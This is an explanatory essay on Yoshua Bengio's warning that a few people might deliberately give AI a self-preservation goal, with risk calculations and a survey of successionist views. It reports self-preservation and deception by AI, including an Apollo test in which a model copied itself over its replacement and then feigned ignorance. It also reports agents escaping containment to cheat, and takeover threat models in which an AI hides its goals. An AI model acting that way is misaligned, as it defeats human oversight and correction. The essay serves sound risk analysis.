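# Yoshua Bengio's warning about people who would welcome AI replacing humanity

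## What Bengio said, and when

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He has warned of catastrophic risks from AI since 2023, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding that aims to build AI systems without goals of their own, as The Next Web reported in *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*.

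Bengio has warned that a small number of people might deliberately build an AI that displaces humanity because they would be glad to see it happen. The view that such a replacement would be acceptable or good, at least under some conditions, is called successionism. Bengio began to speak of these people some months after the May 2023 essay to which commentators often trace the warning. That essay contains much of the reasoning but does not mention people who would welcome the replacement.

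Bengio uses "rogue AI" to mean an autonomous AI that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that is smarter than humans in all areas. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people intend and value. A self-preservation goal is a goal of continuing to exist. People may give an AI this goal on purpose, or it may arise because an AI can't finish any task once someone has turned it off.

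### The essay of May 2023

Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* on his website on 23 May 2023, two months after signing an open letter that called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. He set out definitions, two hypotheses and three claims, and answered objections as he went.

Bengio's first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. Anyone who rejects this, he argues, must either assume that human thought has a supernatural ingredient or deny computational functionalism, the view that intelligence comes down to causal relations and computations that could run on other hardware. The second hypothesis is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass humans, because computers have advantages over brains. A program can read the whole internet, copy itself onto many machines,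 and pool what all the copies learn. It can also run on a cluster of 10,000 AI chips that draws something like a million watts, compared with about 12 for a brain.

Bengio concludes from these hypotheses that someone could build a superintelligent AI that sets and pursues its own goals, perhaps as steps toward goals that people gave it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, already produces weaker goal-directed programs. He then claims that such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. For instance, an AI asked to fix the climate might design a virus that kills much of the human population, since humans are the main obstacle. Finally, he claims that a rogue AI becomes possible as soon as researchers know the principles for building superintelligence.

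This result is more modest than it may look. Bengio concedes that the middle claim nearly follows from his definitions, and the last is only about what could happen. He also grants the objection that being able to build something doesn't mean anyone will. He spends the rest of the essay replying to it by listing ways people might make the possibility real, so much of the argument depends on what he says about human motives.

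The catalogue opens under the heading "Genocidal Humans". Bengio writes that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone with the skills and means to build one with the explicit aim of destroying humanity or a part of it. He lists motives and causes already behind human violence, including anger, which often comes from injustice; hate, which may come from racism, conspiracy theories or religious cults; sociopathy; and psychological instability and psychotic episodes. These do limited damage at present because they are somewhat rare and because individuals seldom have the means to harm humanity as a whole. A public recipe for rogue AI would remove the second limit. Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which take huge capital and expertise and destroy one city or region per bomb. He also puts little trust in built-in safeguards, because users found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions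 within months of its release. If hardware keeps getting cheaper and capable models stay open to all, he expects that any hacker will be able to add genocidal instructions to one.

AI could also become dangerous without anyone intending harm. An army that wants an agent for cyberwar, or a company competing for market share, may get a stronger system by giving it more autonomy, and the system may then adopt harmful subgoals while pursuing a harmless goal. An AI may also discover how to cheat its reward mechanism, and could then put maintaining its reward above everything else people asked of it. Competition among developers also tends to favour more autonomous systems.

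The other passage that bears on the later warning is headed "Our Fascination with the Creation of Human-Like Entities". Bengio writes that many researchers are drawn to the idea of machines with emotions, human appearance and even consciousness. He compares them to the scientist in horror fiction who feels "a kind of parental emotion" toward the creature in the laboratory, and remarks that this usually ends badly. He argues that evolution gave all animals a strong survival instinct because those without one died out, and that this was tolerable as long as no single animal had massive destructive power. A superintelligent AI with the same instinct could have that power. Bengio concludes that designers should leave survival instincts out altogether, so AI systems "should not be like us at all". The safest kind he can imagine has a scientific understanding of the world but no agency.

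Bengio's essay does not mention people who would welcome the replacement of humanity. It describes genocidal humans who are angry, hateful or ill, and fascinated researchers who are fond of their machines and wish nobody harm. Later editing does not explain the absence, because an earlier stored copy of the essay has the same two passages and a reader's repost from May 2023 has the same list of genocidal motives. Bengio has since softened at least one other sentence, which said that rogue AIs "are goal-driven" and now says that "the most likely cases" are.

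To reduce the number of genocidal humans, Bengio recommends less poverty and inequality, schooling that strengthens compassion and critical thinking, and mental health care for everyone. These measures might help with rage and psychosis, but they would do little to change the mind of a prosperous, healthy engineer who has concluded after careful thought that machines deserve to replace humanity.

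### Four kinds of people

Since 2023, Bengio has described four kinds of people who might bring about a rogue AI. He doesn't always distinguish between them, and press reports do so even less often.

| Who | What they want | How their AI becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| People who want humans dead | The destruction of humanity or part of it | They instruct it to kill |
| People who welcome replacement | A future that belongs to more intelligent machines | They give it independence and a self-preservation goal |
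| People who want human-like companions | A machine with feelings and a personality | They copy human drives into it, the will to survive included |
| Careless people | Profit, military advantage, a scientific result | They fail to notice or prevent a harmful goal |

A successionist, someone who welcomes the replacement of humanity by AI, need not hate anybody. Such a person might hope that the last humans live comfortably, so "genocidal" is a poor label for the group. Successionists and people who love human-like machines may well end up building the same product, an AI that puts its own continued existence first. If they learned that it threatened humanity, the person who loves human-like machines would presumably be horrified and try to undo the mistake, while the successionist might see no mistake at all.

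### How the explicit claim emerged

Through the summer of 2023, Bengio spoke mostly about people using AI maliciously or mistakenly. In an interview that year with The New Yorker Radio Hour, he imagined that scientists had learned to build both a safe AI and a dangerous one. The laboratories might choose the safe version, he said, but "somebody anywhere in the world" with enough computing power could choose the dangerous one. He did not say why anyone would. Before a public debate in Toronto on 22 June, he told The Hub that powerful and accessible AI would almost certainly reach people with "malicious intentions or misguided understanding".

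Two days after the debate Bengio published his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. It includes a formula for the probability of catastrophe and answers to some twenty objections. One question is why anyone in their right mind would ask a computer to destroy humanity. Bengio cites the history of genocide and war, and adds that a few people with "violent or misguided intentions" would suffice. In another answer he returns to the human-like machines of the May essay. He writes that an AI people design in their own image will "certainly have a self-preservation goal", and that building it amounts to creating a new species. He also asks how anyone could be sure that nobody will program a superhuman AI with a survival goal. This is close to the later warning, but he does not say who might want to do it.

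Bengio raised the possibility of a deliberate act again on 25 July, in testimony to a subcommittee of the US Senate. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) wrote that loss of control may follow when an AI has a goal that includes or implies keeping its own agency, which he equates with a survival objective. This "can be intentional by the human creator", or it may arise as a means to some other goal. He did not explain why a creator would intend it. In September, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) again allowed for both possibilities, describing an AI that "is given or develops" a strong self-preservation goal. The malicious actors he had in mind there were terrorist organisations and organised crime.

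Bengio added the motive that fall in an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, published in 2024 in Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. He said a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell had persuaded him in 2019 that making AI safe was harder than he had assumed. More recently he had realised that even a reliable method for safe AI would not be enough, because someone could apply the same method unsafely. The person doing so might be a bad actor, or one of "a small minority of people" who would like AI to surpass humans in intelligence, to be independent of them, and to have its own history, interests and drive for self-preservation. He argued that this makes the case for worry much shorter, because it no longer needs the complicated arguments about alignment. When Lovely brought up Google co-founder Larry Page's reported charge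 that such worries are speciesist (that they give machines' interests less weight because machines are not human), Bengio replied that working toward such AI should be a crime.

This is an early and slightly imprecise version of the claim, because a person can want independent machines without wanting humanity gone. Bengio then explained the wish for such machines by saying that humans want to make machines in their own image, which is the motive of the fascinated researchers in the May essay. He also said he did not know whether the outcome would be extinction.

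Bengio stated the warning more clearly in July 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Replying to people who expect superintelligence to be kind, he argues that an AI with a self-preservation goal would resist being turned off, and that a plausible way to prevent that would be to control humans or get rid of them. Bargaining would not protect humanity either, because deals hold only while neither side can count on defeating the other. "As I keep saying", Bengio writes, the self-preservation goal could come as a "gift" from a few people "who would welcome AI overlords". He suggests that "maybe" they value intelligence over humanity, but he doesn't name them or estimate how many there are. His earlier interview with Lovely is one occasion that "keep saying" could refer to.

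Bengio says twice more in the same essay that the simplest way for an AI to get a dangerous goal is for a human to give it one. He discusses the people who want to speed up AI development in a different section, where he often sees a financial motive, pointing to very rich individuals and corporate lobbies with a stake in short-term profit. He evidently did not consider them the same people as the minority who would welcome AI overlords.

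The best-known version comes from an interview with CNBC at a youth summit in Montreal in September 2024. CNBC published it that November, and its sister station NBC Philadelphia carried the text as *AI systems could 'turn against humans'*. Bengio spoke of "people who might be happy to see humanity replaced by machines". He called them a fringe, but one that can have "a lot of power" and could act on its wishes unless the right guardrails are in place. The emphasis on power was new. In May 2023 he had said the danger came from cheap hardware and a recipe that any hacker could follow. In the CNBC interview he also said that the most capable systems cost billions and that very few organisations and countries can build them. If so, a successionist with an ordinary job matters less than one who runs or funds a laboratory. Retellings soon dropped the "might". Futurism's *Intelligence gives power.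 So who's going to control that power?* describes an elite tech fringe that wants AI to replace humans.

In February 2025 Bengio and several co-authors included the point in a technical proposal for what they call Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. They wrote that "people who would be happy to see humanity replaced with ASI" may intentionally give an AI self-preservation goals, and they distinguished these people from well-intentioned ones who want to interact with a more human-like entity. They added that some individuals may regard replacement as a "natural" step in evolution toward greater intelligence, and that others may prize intelligence while caring relatively little about human flourishing. But their main reason to expect self-preservation goals is that survival is useful for achieving almost any other goal. This is compatible with the 2024 essay,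 since the simplest explanation of a danger need not be the most probable one, but it shows that successionists are a secondary concern in his wider argument.

Experiments have since strengthened the part of that argument that doesn't depend on successionists. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio described a test by the research group Apollo in which an AI system found files saying that a new version would replace it. The system planned to copy itself over its successor, ran the command to do so, and then pretended not to know what had happened when a person asked. Nobody had explicitly asked it to preserve itself. Bengio also discussed models that anyone can download and modify, and mentioned "crazy people" who "might want to see humanity disappear" and who could give a powerful system goals opposed to humanity's just by typing the right instructions. These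 people are closer to the genocidal humans he described in 2023.

In October 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported Bengio's concern that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own. In May 2026, The Next Web presented the same interview as a renewed warning.

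## Could a few willing people be enough?

The warning comes down to five premises, which Bengio defends in different places:

1. People learn how to build superintelligence, at a price that more than a few organisations can pay.
2. Someone with access to it would like AI to replace humanity and is willing to act.
3. That person gives an AI a self-preservation goal and the independence to pursue it.
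4. Such an AI has reason to prevent people from shutting it down, and so to take power away from them.
5. Humanity's defences fail.

If all five are true, humanity could lose control of AI even after researchers had learned to make it safe.

### The formula of June 2023

In his FAQ of June 2023, Bengio asked readers to estimate the probability of four statements, all on the assumption that governments make no relevant change in regulation:

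- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: given A, someone will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong self-preservation goal.
- D: given A, and given B or C, existing defences will protect humanity from catastrophe.

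If PA, PB, PC and PD are the four probabilities, the risk of catastrophe is roughly

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the chance that someone does B or C. The chance that nobody does either is the chance that nobody does B times the chance that nobody does C, and the middle part is one minus that product. The last part is the chance that defences fail.

People who welcome replacement (successionists) fall mainly under C, since they would give an AI independence and a will to survive. A successionist who instead ordered an AI to kill everyone would fall under B. But C also covers careless developers and people who want a human-like companion, so we can learn little from PC about successionists alone.

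The FAQ gives no values for the four probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrations. Suppose PA is 0.5, PB is 0.3, PC is 0.5 and PD is 0.8. The chance that someone does B or C is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65, and the total risk is 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.2, or 6.5%. Reducing PC to 0.2 lowers the total risk to 4.4%.

| Illustrative case | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.5% |
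| Far fewer people make an AI misaligned | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.4% |
| Successionists vanish, careless people remain | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.8% |
| A survival goal arises whatever anyone intends | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Defences fail half as often | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.3% |

If careless people alone would bring PC to 0.4, successionists add less than one percentage point to the risk. If a survival goal would arise anyway, they add nothing. Better defences reduce the risk more than either change to PC, because they work against every kind of rogue AI.

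Bengio also recommends averaging the product over all the values an expert considers possible, which can change the result substantially. For example, suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI advances quickly, so PA is 0.8 and PD is only 0.6. In the other, AI advances slowly, so PA is 0.2, and defences always work, so PD is 1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.8, but the risk is now 10.4%, because superhuman AI is most likely to arrive in the future with weaker defences.

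### Who would have the means

In 2023 Bengio gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman AI. In a talk in April 2025, he cited measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months. That trend makes it easier to believe that people will soon know how to build superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a midsize company will be able to pay for it.

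In the 2024 CNBC interview, Bengio said that some of these people are powerful, which was his answer to the objection that a fringe doesn't have billions of dollars' worth of computing power. He could also answer that a person can obtain a system without paying to train it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and users can then delete the code that contains safety conditions or retrain the model to remove its safety training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), whose steering committee included Bengio, says that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

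An executive or engineer at a leading laboratory can use the strongest AI in the world, but there are few such people, and their colleagues might notice what they were doing. Anyone can download an open model, but it will be some months out of date, and running a very large one still takes a lot of hardware. So the argument can't assume that a large number of potential builders all have the best AI.

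### How many people it takes

Bengio's case for the second premise is that a few people are enough. If 10,000 people have access to a superhuman AI, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of deliberately turning it loose, the chance that nobody does is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one person does is therefore about 63%, even though almost all of them are harmless. With only 10 people, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

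This explains a remark in the FAQ that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". In the example, that restriction reduces the chance that someone acts by a factor of about 630.

The calculation holds only if the ten people are no more likely to act than the other 9,990. They may well be more likely, because people who run or join AI laboratories have often thought for years about machines smarter than humans, and some may have come to like the idea of being succeeded by them. If each of the ten had a 1 in 100 chance of acting, the chance of at least one doing so would be 9.6%, nearly a hundred times the earlier figure. Limiting access therefore also requires some care about who keeps it. Bengio suggests that a committee should decide what to ask of a newly built superior AI, as with nuclear weapons, so that no one can make that decision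 alone. This would stop a lone successionist, but not a laboratory whose leaders share the same outlook.

There is no good estimate of the chance that any one person would act to help AI replace humanity, which is much lower than the chance that the person would be pleased by the result. Many people hold radical views about the future and never act on them. Bengio's examples of genocide and war show that humans sometimes do terrible things on a large scale, but most of the perpetrators expected their own side to survive.

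### Giving an AI the will to survive

The third premise doesn't require people to have much technical skill if an AI follows instructions in ordinary language. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio told Robert Wiblin that somebody who wants AI to replace humanity could just remove the guardrail or tell the AI, "fend for yourself".

If researchers can't reliably make an AI pursue the goals they choose, a successionist who tries to give an AI the goal of survival may also fail. The AI might drop that goal or shut down when someone asks. But the successionist has the easier job, because nearly any lasting goal will give an AI a reason to keep itself running, while a safety researcher has to get an AI to value the right things in every situation.

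That is also why the AI might not need a successionist. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this the main reason to expect self-preservation goals. Bengio added in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that AI systems may also pick up the goal from the human writing they learn to imitate, in which survival and control over one's own circumstances are constant themes. When he writes that an AI "seeks" something, he means it behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, and he makes no claim about consciousness.

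The evidence for accidental self-preservation is growing but still limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control. It assessed whether each study's test measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which means that there is some evidence for it, but with serious weaknesses. The rating is not an estimate of probability. None of the 19 studies did well on whether the result would hold outside the laboratory, and the newest systems in them date from mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from an international panel that Bengio leads, similarly finds that AI has become better in tests at things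 that could undermine human control, but that nobody can yet reliably determine whether this will scale up to actual loss of control.

The incidents in Bengio's September essay are more recent. AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. This is good evidence that AI systems can do serious things that nobody asked them to do. It is weaker evidence that they try to preserve themselves, since an agent can escape containment just to get a better score.

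Uuk and colleagues left out cases in which humans intend the loss of control, so their doubts don't count against the successionist scenario. For now, accidental loss of control looks like the larger danger, because it can happen without anyone wanting AI to replace humanity, and many companies are building agents. Deliberate loss of control would become more important if researchers learned to prevent the accidental kind. Bengio told Wiblin that he now sees a way to avoid unintended loss of control, but added that someone who wants AI to replace humanity would still be a problem.

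### From survival to conflict

The fourth premise rests on Bengio's argument that a superintelligent AI with a strong self-preservation goal would have reason to control humans or get rid of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues write that while such an AI still needed human labour, it could work towards this by influencing political leaders, paying people to carry out tasks, or hacking critical infrastructure. They say that while it was weaker than humanity, its best plan would be to hide its goals and pretend to be aligned.

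A lot depends on how strongly the AI wants to survive. If it cared about survival only moderately, or cared about other things too, it might decide that attacking humans was riskier than being useful to them. But Bengio expects this to last only until the AI can overpower humans. An AI that knew a newer version was about to replace it might attack even sooner, despite poor odds, because it would have little to lose.

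A successionist could make the conflict less likely by telling the AI to treat the remaining humans well. Bengio would not find this reassuring, because he argues in the FAQ that a difference in power amplifies even a slight mismatch between what people intend and what an AI pursues. A successionist would also undermine the usual remedy of unplugging the machine. Bengio's FAQ lists several obstacles to unplugging: an AI may gain power too quickly or too quietly for anyone to notice, it can copy itself, and people who depend on its services may resist. A successionist would resist on principle, and could hide copies before anyone else knew there was a problem.

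### Friendly AI systems and defensive laboratories

The best objection to Bengio's argument is probably that a rogue AI would have to defeat other advanced AI systems as well as people. By the time anyone can build a rogue AI, humanity will have such systems, and most of them will presumably be on its side. Bengio's 2023 essay on rogue AI hardly deals with this objection.

In the FAQ, Bengio agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AI systems would help. He mainly worries that someone will find a better algorithm which, once scaled up with existing data and computing power, produces a sudden jump in intelligence. Whoever controlled that AI would have "something like dynamite in their hands". In his 2025 talk, he said that one developer may also get far ahead of everyone else once AI designs the next generation of AI.

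A sudden jump would help a successionist inside the laboratory where it happened, or one who stole the result. It would hurt a successionist with a downloaded model, who would face defenders with much better AI. But that lead might not be enough if attacking is easier than defending. Casper and colleagues report that new AI capabilities abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and an attacker needs only one serious vulnerability that defenders haven't fixed. Partly for this reason, their document now treats preparing society for failures and misuse as its own research area.

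If nobody solves alignment, humanity will have no AI defenders it can trust, but careless developers could well cause a catastrophe without any successionists. If researchers do solve it, a deliberate act becomes one of the main ways left to get a rogue AI, but trustworthy defenders will exist too. Successionists matter most if alignment is solved and defence is still harder than attack, or if one of them works for whoever is far ahead in AI.

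Bengio's "Plan B", proposed in his 2023 article for the *Journal of Democracy*, is a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. The laboratories would get most of their funding from the public but be independent of any government. They would share their advances with each other and keep them secret from everyone else, because a rogue AI could read anything on the internet and plan around it. If one laboratory produced a rogue AI, "intentionally or unintentionally", that AI would face several good AI systems at least as capable.

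The plan thus accounts for the possibility of a traitor inside one of the laboratories. It also gives more people access to the most advanced AI. If five laboratories each have ten trusted people, fifty people might misuse it. That added risk is reasonable if the defenders usually win, but not if a single attack can do irreversible damage. Secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to check whether the laboratories were doing their job.

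### Why a safe design is only a partial remedy

Bengio's own technical work mostly aims to prevent accidents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design of Scientist AI, his proposed system without goals. The system learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given its data. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that it explains human goals and lies instead of copying them. The training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. A guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate the harm an answer or action would cause, and blocks it if the estimate is too high.

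The paper contains a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even with its guardrail in place. This is an important result if the assumptions hold in a real system. But the proof doesn't cover people who intentionally use an honest predictor to do harm, and according to the paper, the predictor can still become part of an agent.

Turning a predictor into an agent isn't complicated. Someone asks the predictor what to do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, feeds back what happened, and asks again. Bengio pointed out in the FAQ that a program called Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT. When an audience member asked him in 2025 whether a superintelligent predictor would naturally become an agent, he replied that it would happen only if people decided to do it. This is reassuring about accidents, but a successionist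 might decide to do it. A commenter on Wiblin's interview added that many people would simply ask a Scientist AI how to build superintelligence.

Other technical measures may limit the damage. Casper and colleagues recommend filtering dangerous material out of training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove from an open model. They also recommend testing, before release, what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. Filtering could keep a rogue AI from knowing how to make a weapon, at least for a while, but it would not stop anyone from giving the AI a survival goal.

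### Limiting access without mass surveillance

A safe design can't stop someone who chooses not to use it, so Bengio also wants to limit who can build and run the most powerful systems. In the FAQ he proposes that developers keep the code and parameters of these systems private, along with some important engineering tricks. Ideally, he would have neutral international organisations develop them, in something like a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory. He would restrict access to a superhuman AI only if its developers can't show that it is safe. He has also said that working toward an independent successor to humanity should be a crime.

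These limits have drawbacks besides any delay in the benefits of AI. Bengio warned in the *Journal of Democracy* that licences and restrictions on open models could leave a few people in control of the most dangerous systems, with more power than anyone has ever had. By 2026 he was more worried about this. He told Wiblin that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was probably more likely than loss of control. If so, a policy that lowers the risk from successionists by giving one company or government control of superintelligence might do more harm than good.

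His solution is to both restrict access and divide control. He proposes a treaty, at first among a group of countries, to develop advanced AI only in safe ways, not use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. Shared control also helps against successionists, because a leader who favoured replacement would need the consent of others. But shared control is slow to set up, and governments have to agree to give up an advantage they are now competing for.

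Bengio rejects watching everybody as a way to prevent rogue AI. In the FAQ he writes that authoritarian rulers care mainly about their own power and have nobody to correct their false beliefs, so they could make catastrophic decisions about AI themselves. He prefers the kind of oversight that democracies already apply to weapons, nuclear material and large movements of money. In places he goes further, suggesting for instance that people should have to register in person for any internet account that lets them act online.

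Whether limited oversight is enough depends on how much superhuman AI costs to build. As long as it takes billions of dollars and enormous data centres, inspectors can focus on a few sites. If a midsize company could afford it, as in statement A, inspectors would have to watch thousands of firms, and the monitoring would start to resemble the kind Bengio wants to avoid.

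## Those who think AI succession would be acceptable

Bengio seldom names the people he is worried about. He came closest to doing so in an interview with Garrison Lovely, who asked him about Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Bengio replied that Richard Sutton "has made the same arguments", according to the transcript in Obsolete. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning and, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award.

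Quotations about AI succession often fail to distinguish between several attitudes. A person may expect AI to replace humanity and dread it, or accept the prospect without doing anything about it. Others want it to happen, and a few of them might help bring it about. Bengio's warning is about those few, but most of the published statements show only acceptance.

### What they have said

The best-known image for this view comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him saying that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing the machines that will take over. Moravec thought people should welcome this. His image makes replacement sound like inheritance, since parents expect their children to outlive them, but the comparison doesn't hold if the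 machines replace people by killing them, including their human children.

Page's views are harder to establish because the public knows them through other people's accounts. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, quote a New York Times account in which Page told Elon Musk that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". The physicist Max Tegmark remembered Page arguing at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore repeats this in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, citing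 an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price. The word "desirable" suggests that Page was endorsing this step as well as predicting it, but he may have been picturing a merger in which something of humanity survives.

In a 2015 talk, Sutton asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AIs kill us all. He then asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that he said in July 2023 that AI could "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He told Lovely, who wrote the article, that biological extinction was "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans".

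Sutton's 2023 talk was gentler than these quotations suggest. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, notes that Sutton didn't claim the machines would kill anyone, and that he thought humanity could have a "comfortable retirement" if it managed the transition carefully. The 2015 remark was a question about the worst case, not a plan. Still, Sutton encourages people to welcome succession as well as predicting it. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that the universe has had four great stages, from dust and stars through planets and life to designed beings, and that people should be proud of bringing about the last. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

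Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market research firm, is the most explicit about wanting succession. He argues that the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. On his podcast series of the same name, he and his guests discuss posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", as he writes in the notes to *Joscha Bach*. The word "deserve" sets an important condition, which an AI built in a rush, with no evidence about its experiences or values, would not obviously meet.

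### How common the view is

Price had divided AI leaders and researchers into optimists, who think people can align AI with human interests, and doomers, who want to stop developing AI before it kills everyone. He then met a third group, whom he called "cheerful apocalyptics", who asked what the big deal was. Jaron Lanier, a founder of virtual reality technology, told him that few people think humans should get out of the way, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence". Bengio had told CNBC almost exactly the same thing a year earlier.

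Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed that AI work out how to merge with humans and that people then "take it off the leash", although only a select group would make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

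Vox concludes that this is "not a fringe view". The symposium is good evidence that the view has reached people with access to advanced AI, but weaker evidence that many people hold it. Attendance doesn't imply agreement, and the guests disagreed among themselves. Some were transhumanists who hope to extend human life and improve human minds. Faggella told Brad Carson, a former congressman who spoke in favor of AI as a tool, that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

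It is hard to find a good figure for how many people hold this view. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that 5–10% of people in AI development would find replacement acceptable, but this is no substitute for a survey. Lovely cites a large 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. That figure measures how likely researchers thought a catastrophe was, not whether they would object to it. He also mentions polls in which large majorities of Americans opposed creating superintelligence at all. If the 5–10% estimate were right, a laboratory with a thousand staff would employ 50 to 100 people who would find replacement acceptable. Bengio's argument requires someone who would act on that view, and nobody seems to know how many of these people would.

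### Would it happen anyway?

The case for accepting succession rests on three claims, which its defenders rarely combine in this way. The first is that AI will probably take over from humanity whatever anyone does. The second is that the AIs could have experiences and values as good as ours, or better. The third is that preferring humans merely because they are human is a prejudice, like racism. If all three are true, resisting succession looks both futile and wrong.

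Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Bengio would accept most of this but dispute the first step. Countries that agree on little else have signed treaties on nuclear weapons, and agreement on AI among a few of them may be enough as long as only a few organisations can afford to build the most powerful systems.

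In a talk in Singapore, Sutton urged people to "resist the calls for centralised control" because central authorities may abuse their power and become authoritarian, NUS News reported. This is a serious worry, and Bengio shares it. But it means that succession is inevitable partly because people might take Sutton's advice. If they coordinated instead, the first step of his argument could turn out to be false.

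Sutton's conclusion also covers more than replacement by AI, since he speaks of succession to AI "or augmented humans". A world run by people with improved brains is very different from one without people. Even if AI were certain to take over eventually, it would matter a great deal to everyone now alive whether that happened in ten years or in a thousand.

### Would the successors have lives worth having?

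Faggella told his symposium that the capacity for experience and moral value is like a flame, perhaps the rarest thing in the universe. Humanity carries this flame for now, but AI might carry it much further. On this view, the successor must be conscious, or that capacity would be lost when it replaced humanity.

Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. An AI trained on human writing may describe feelings because people do, so what it says about its feelings is poor evidence. The view of the researcher who was content for the human spirit to live on in AI also depends on AI preserving more than human text. A library preserves human text too, and few people would consider it an adequate replacement for humanity.

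The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça made a more cautious proposal in 2024. They regard human extinction as a tragedy and suggest preparing AI successors in case runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic wipes out humanity. They even consider successors without subjective experience. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their paper, agrees that it can be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case, but raises several problems.

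One objection to creating AI successors as insurance against extinction is that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. Another is that a rogue superintelligence could interfere with the plan, for instance to take the successors' computing power. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might be able to stop it. But in that case people would already have safe AI strong enough to defeat a rogue one, and could presumably use it to save humanity. The insurance therefore makes more sense against a pandemic than against AI. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI might itself be a tolerable successor. One commentator finds this unlikely, because in the usual scenarios that AI is an unconscious tool relentlessly pursuing a badly specified goal.

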